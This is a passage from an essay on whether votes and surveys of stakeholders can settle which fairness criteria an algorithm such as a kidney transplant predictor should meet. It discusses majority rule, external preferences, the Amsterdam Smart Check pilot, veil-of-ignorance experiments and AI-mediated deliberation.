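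These theorems also assume that there is a right answer independent of the vote. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a standard society had constructed before the vote would be enough. Respondents would still need to know which question they were answering. Someone rating a tool's fairness might be judging whether it serves patients in general or whether it fits their own values, and two people could give different ratings without disagreeing about either.

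It is hard to argue both that crowds get better results and that everyone should have an equal say. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the first argument needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. People who make the second argument usually do so because they do not want to impose such a standard on others.

### When a majority decides how to treat a minority

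Fairness criteria often protect people whom a majority might neglect, so it seems odd to let the majority decide how much they count. Averaging stakeholders' weights can make the problem worse by letting a minority win less than its share of disputes. Waldron replies that losing a vote is not the same as suffering an injustice, and that minorities can also be wrong about their rights. For Waldron, a decision is tyranny of the majority only if it is unjust and the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of Black legislators. Waldron thinks such votes are rare where most people take rights seriously. For example, many women oppose abortion rights, and many white Americans support affirmative action.

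Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, provide some evidence on how often opinions differ by group. They ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated people with similar records alike, and others read about one that favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups. In both experiments, participants rated equal treatment highest, and people of all political views and racial groups disliked the algorithm that favoured privileged groups.

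Participants disagreed about favouring the marginalised. For hiring, liberals supported it more than conservatives, and race made no significant difference. For bail, non-White participants rated it about as highly as equal treatment, while White participants rated it as poorly as they rated favouring the privileged. The effect of race was small, and the non-White category combined very different groups. Still, two thirds of the participants were White, so a vote on this bail algorithm could have divided people in the way Waldron worries about. The hiring results fit Waldron's expectation better.

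Constitutional rights can protect a minority even when it loses the vote. *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon, 2008) argues that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. Even if judges understand rights no better than legislators do, a second veto makes sense if failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much. But when the choice is between predictors, blocking one leaves another in use, and that one may harm a different group. A veto that answers the patient's complaint about predictive equality could give the surgeon a stronger complaint about predictive parity.

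Discrimination law also limits which survey results a hospital can act on. Lima and colleagues note that their algorithm favouring marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States, after recent decisions against affirmative action in university admissions. It might be lawful in the European Union, where the law takes historical disadvantage into account. Majority support would not make the algorithm lawful in the United States, but the majority could still be morally right to support it.

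One of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's two further objections to counting everyone's views equally is that a majority has no authority over people whom it does not treat with equal concern and respect. For example, terrorists who vote on a hostage's fate gain no legitimacy by giving the hostage a vote. Waldron accepts that voters must take one another's rights seriously, but argues that they do not need to be right about what those rights are, since no political system could meet that standard.

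Dworkin's other objection, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), concerns external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get. Suppose 50 younger and 50 older patients each vote for the predictor that serves their own age group, so the vote is tied. If ten healthy people also vote for the younger group's predictor because they think older lives matter less, it wins by 60 to 50. The older patients lose because of what others think of them, although they have as much at stake as the younger patients. Robert Goodin argued in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that it can be better to filter out some preferences before counting than to rely on rights to block bad results.

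Excluding all external preferences would leave very little of the kidney surveys, because most healthy respondents were judging how a tool treats other people. It would also exclude generous preferences along with hostile ones. A narrower filter would keep sincere judgements about fairness and remove contempt, but researchers cannot tell which of these a rating reflects. Someone who isn't bothered by a gap between age groups may have a medical reason or may not care about older people. To apply the filter, researchers would have to ask respondents for their reasons and decide which to believe.

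Respondents may also lack relevant facts. Telukunta and colleagues gave this explanation for what they took to be the public's view on age. Supplying the facts may not change respondents' minds, however. In both of Lima and colleagues' experiments, some participants first read two paragraphs on past and present discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, but this had no significant effect on their ratings of the algorithms. Participants also disagreed about which groups were marginalised, so a summary that researchers considered factual might have seemed partisan to some of them.

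Leaving the decision to experts would exclude everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them reliably enough to justify that exclusion. Experts on kidney survival can tell respondents how a longer wait harms older patients, but their expertise does not determine how much that harm should count.

### Value judgements that come before the vote

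Baum argues that anyone who wants a decision to reflect society's values must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A vote cannot settle all of these questions, because someone must choose the voters, the ballot and the counting rule before it is held. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote through elections in which only men could take part.

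The projects described earlier differed in whom they counted as stakeholders. The food charity left out the people who ate the food, and the OPTN's kidney exercise probably included few patients still waiting for a transplant. Future patients may live under a rule for longer than anyone who voted on it, but they can take part only if someone speaks for them. Donors' relatives and people who pay for the health system also have a stake, though it differs from the patients'.

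Measurement can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains relative to present ones. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6% a year, which means valuing future gains more than present ones, to infinity, which means giving future gains no value. Some of the studies were about money and others about health, but much of the variation seems to come from the method. People's behaviour can also conflict with what they say. For an environmentalist who drives fast, a questionnaire about driving and a record of their speed would give different results, and a researcher has to decide which one to use.

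Choosing a rule for combining answers is another moral choice. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes moral aggregation, which combines different values, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. A fairness survey uses social aggregation to settle a question of moral aggregation. This is especially difficult when people refuse to trade off certain values, as did the participant in the kidney exercise who thought that prior living donors should always come first. If another participant says the same about children, a weighted average has to override at least one of them.

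Seth Baum concludes that the case for basing an AI system's ethics on society's views is weak, because designers cannot avoid making ethical choices of their own. But some of these choices are easier to defend than others, and researchers can check how much they affect the result. If a predictor wins under several reasonable definitions of the group and several counting rules, the hospital has a much better case for using it than if it wins only under the combination the hospital chose.

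### Rejecting every option

A vote over weights assumes that people want one of the available systems. Suppose 30 of 100 respondents prefer Version 1 of the predictor, 15 prefer Version 2, and 55 want the hospital to use neither. If the analyst leaves out the 55, Version 1 has the support of two thirds of the remaining respondents. If the survey forces the 55 to choose, the published weights will not show that most respondents wanted neither version.

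In *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi describe how this happened with school places in San Francisco. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm matched children to schools. Researching the schools took a lot of work, and parents without a car or free time had fewer realistic choices. A group representing African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that their children would not have to leave for a better education. No ranking of existing schools could express that demand. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. In 2018 the school board voted to replace the system.

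The people affected by a model can reject the whole project, as happened with a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to decide which ones officials should investigate. City officials decided that it should wrongly flag people from different groups at similar rates, a fairness criterion close to predictive equality. In autumn 2021, they presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates.

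The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council did not want the city to score applicants at all, so no set of weights over error rates could have met its objection.

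The city went ahead, but its first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates. In a 2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023 the official in charge announced the end of the pilot.

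The pilot confirmed the council's fear of discrimination, but it did not show whether a more accurate and less biased model would have violated anyone's rights. The views of fifteen committee members also cannot establish what most welfare recipients want, let alone most residents. Rejecting Smart Check meant keeping the caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased against Dutch nationals and women, according to the city's analysis. A survey that lets people reject every new system should therefore include information on how well the existing process works.

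### Limiting the vote or changing who counts

One remedy is to fix some limits in advance and let people vote on whatever remains. If a hospital rules out any gap above 0.15 in predictive equality or predictive parity, Version 2 of the kidney predictor fails, and stakeholders can choose between Versions 1 and 3. If the limit is 0.10, all three fail. Whoever sets the limit can have more influence than the voters, and because the criteria conflict, strict limits on several of them may leave nothing to vote on. Many participants in the credit studies set their own pass marks, which is some evidence that people think in terms of limits. But those studies did not test whether limits followed by a vote lead to fairer decisions.

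Another remedy gives extra weight to the people a decision affects most. If 10 of 100 voters are patients and each patient's vote counts five times, patients have 50 of the 140 votes, or 36%. This abandons May's condition that all voters count equally, on the grounds that some have more at stake. Lima and colleagues' bail results suggest that such a change could alter a decision, but they cannot show that the new decision would be better. Extra weight also does little to settle disagreements among the people affected. Younger and older patients both depend on the kidney predictor, and giving each patient five votes does not change the balance of votes between the two groups.

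### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Researchers can instead ask people to choose as if they did not know who they would be. Behind this veil of ignorance, nobody can favour their own group. But the veil alone does not determine the weights. The earlier example compared policies that give two people utilities of (4, 4) and (1, 9). In John Harsanyi's version of the veil, the chooser has an equal chance of being either person, so (1, 9) is better because its average is higher. In John Rawls's version, the chooser does not know the probabilities and so protects the worst-off person, which favours (4, 4).

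Experiments have also produced both kinds of answer. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that thinking behind a veil made people more willing to choose whatever did the most good overall. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues found that it made people more likely to choose an AI assistant that helped the worst-off member of a group. Neither team asked participants about weights over fairness criteria. The veil would probably matter most for patients and surgeons, who have a personal stake in the outcome. It would remove little self-interest from a healthy online panel and would not correct mistaken beliefs about transplants.

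### Deliberating before voting

Deliberation can address ignorance more directly, because people hear from others with different experience and can change the question as well as their answers. Feffer and colleagues call for using it alongside voting, citing earlier arguments that the combination can lead to better results than voting alone. Information about consequences seems to help. In 2014, San Francisco's school officials rejected a proposed priority for local children after simulations showed that it would make access to education less equal. But discussion can also spread misleading evidence or lead a group to follow one confident speaker.

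It can also be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier reform of American kidney allocation in which patients, experts and advocates took part in repeated public consultations. Doctors and patient groups praised the resulting algorithm, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues relate this to a problem the political scientist James Fishkin identified, that it is hard to include many people, give them an equal voice and have them think carefully all at once.

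The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers tested in 2024, has been discussed as a possible way to ease this problem. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines these predicted rankings to choose which statements the group sees. The members then vote, write criticisms and receive revised statements. A full round takes about 15 minutes.

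Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the group. Results were similar with a representative sample of the British public.

These are the most extensive results for any of the remedies, but they measure agreement, and people can agree on a statement too vague to use. The patient and the surgeon might both endorse "the predictor should be accurate and fair to every age group" and still disagree about which version to install. A hospital could follow the discussion with a vote on actual predictors and their results. The designers still have to choose how the machine combines people's rankings, and therefore how much each person's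 view counts. One option Tessler and colleagues mention is to amplify minority voices deliberately.

Participants also need some power over the result. Amsterdam's officials met the Participation Council three times, but the council could not stop the project.
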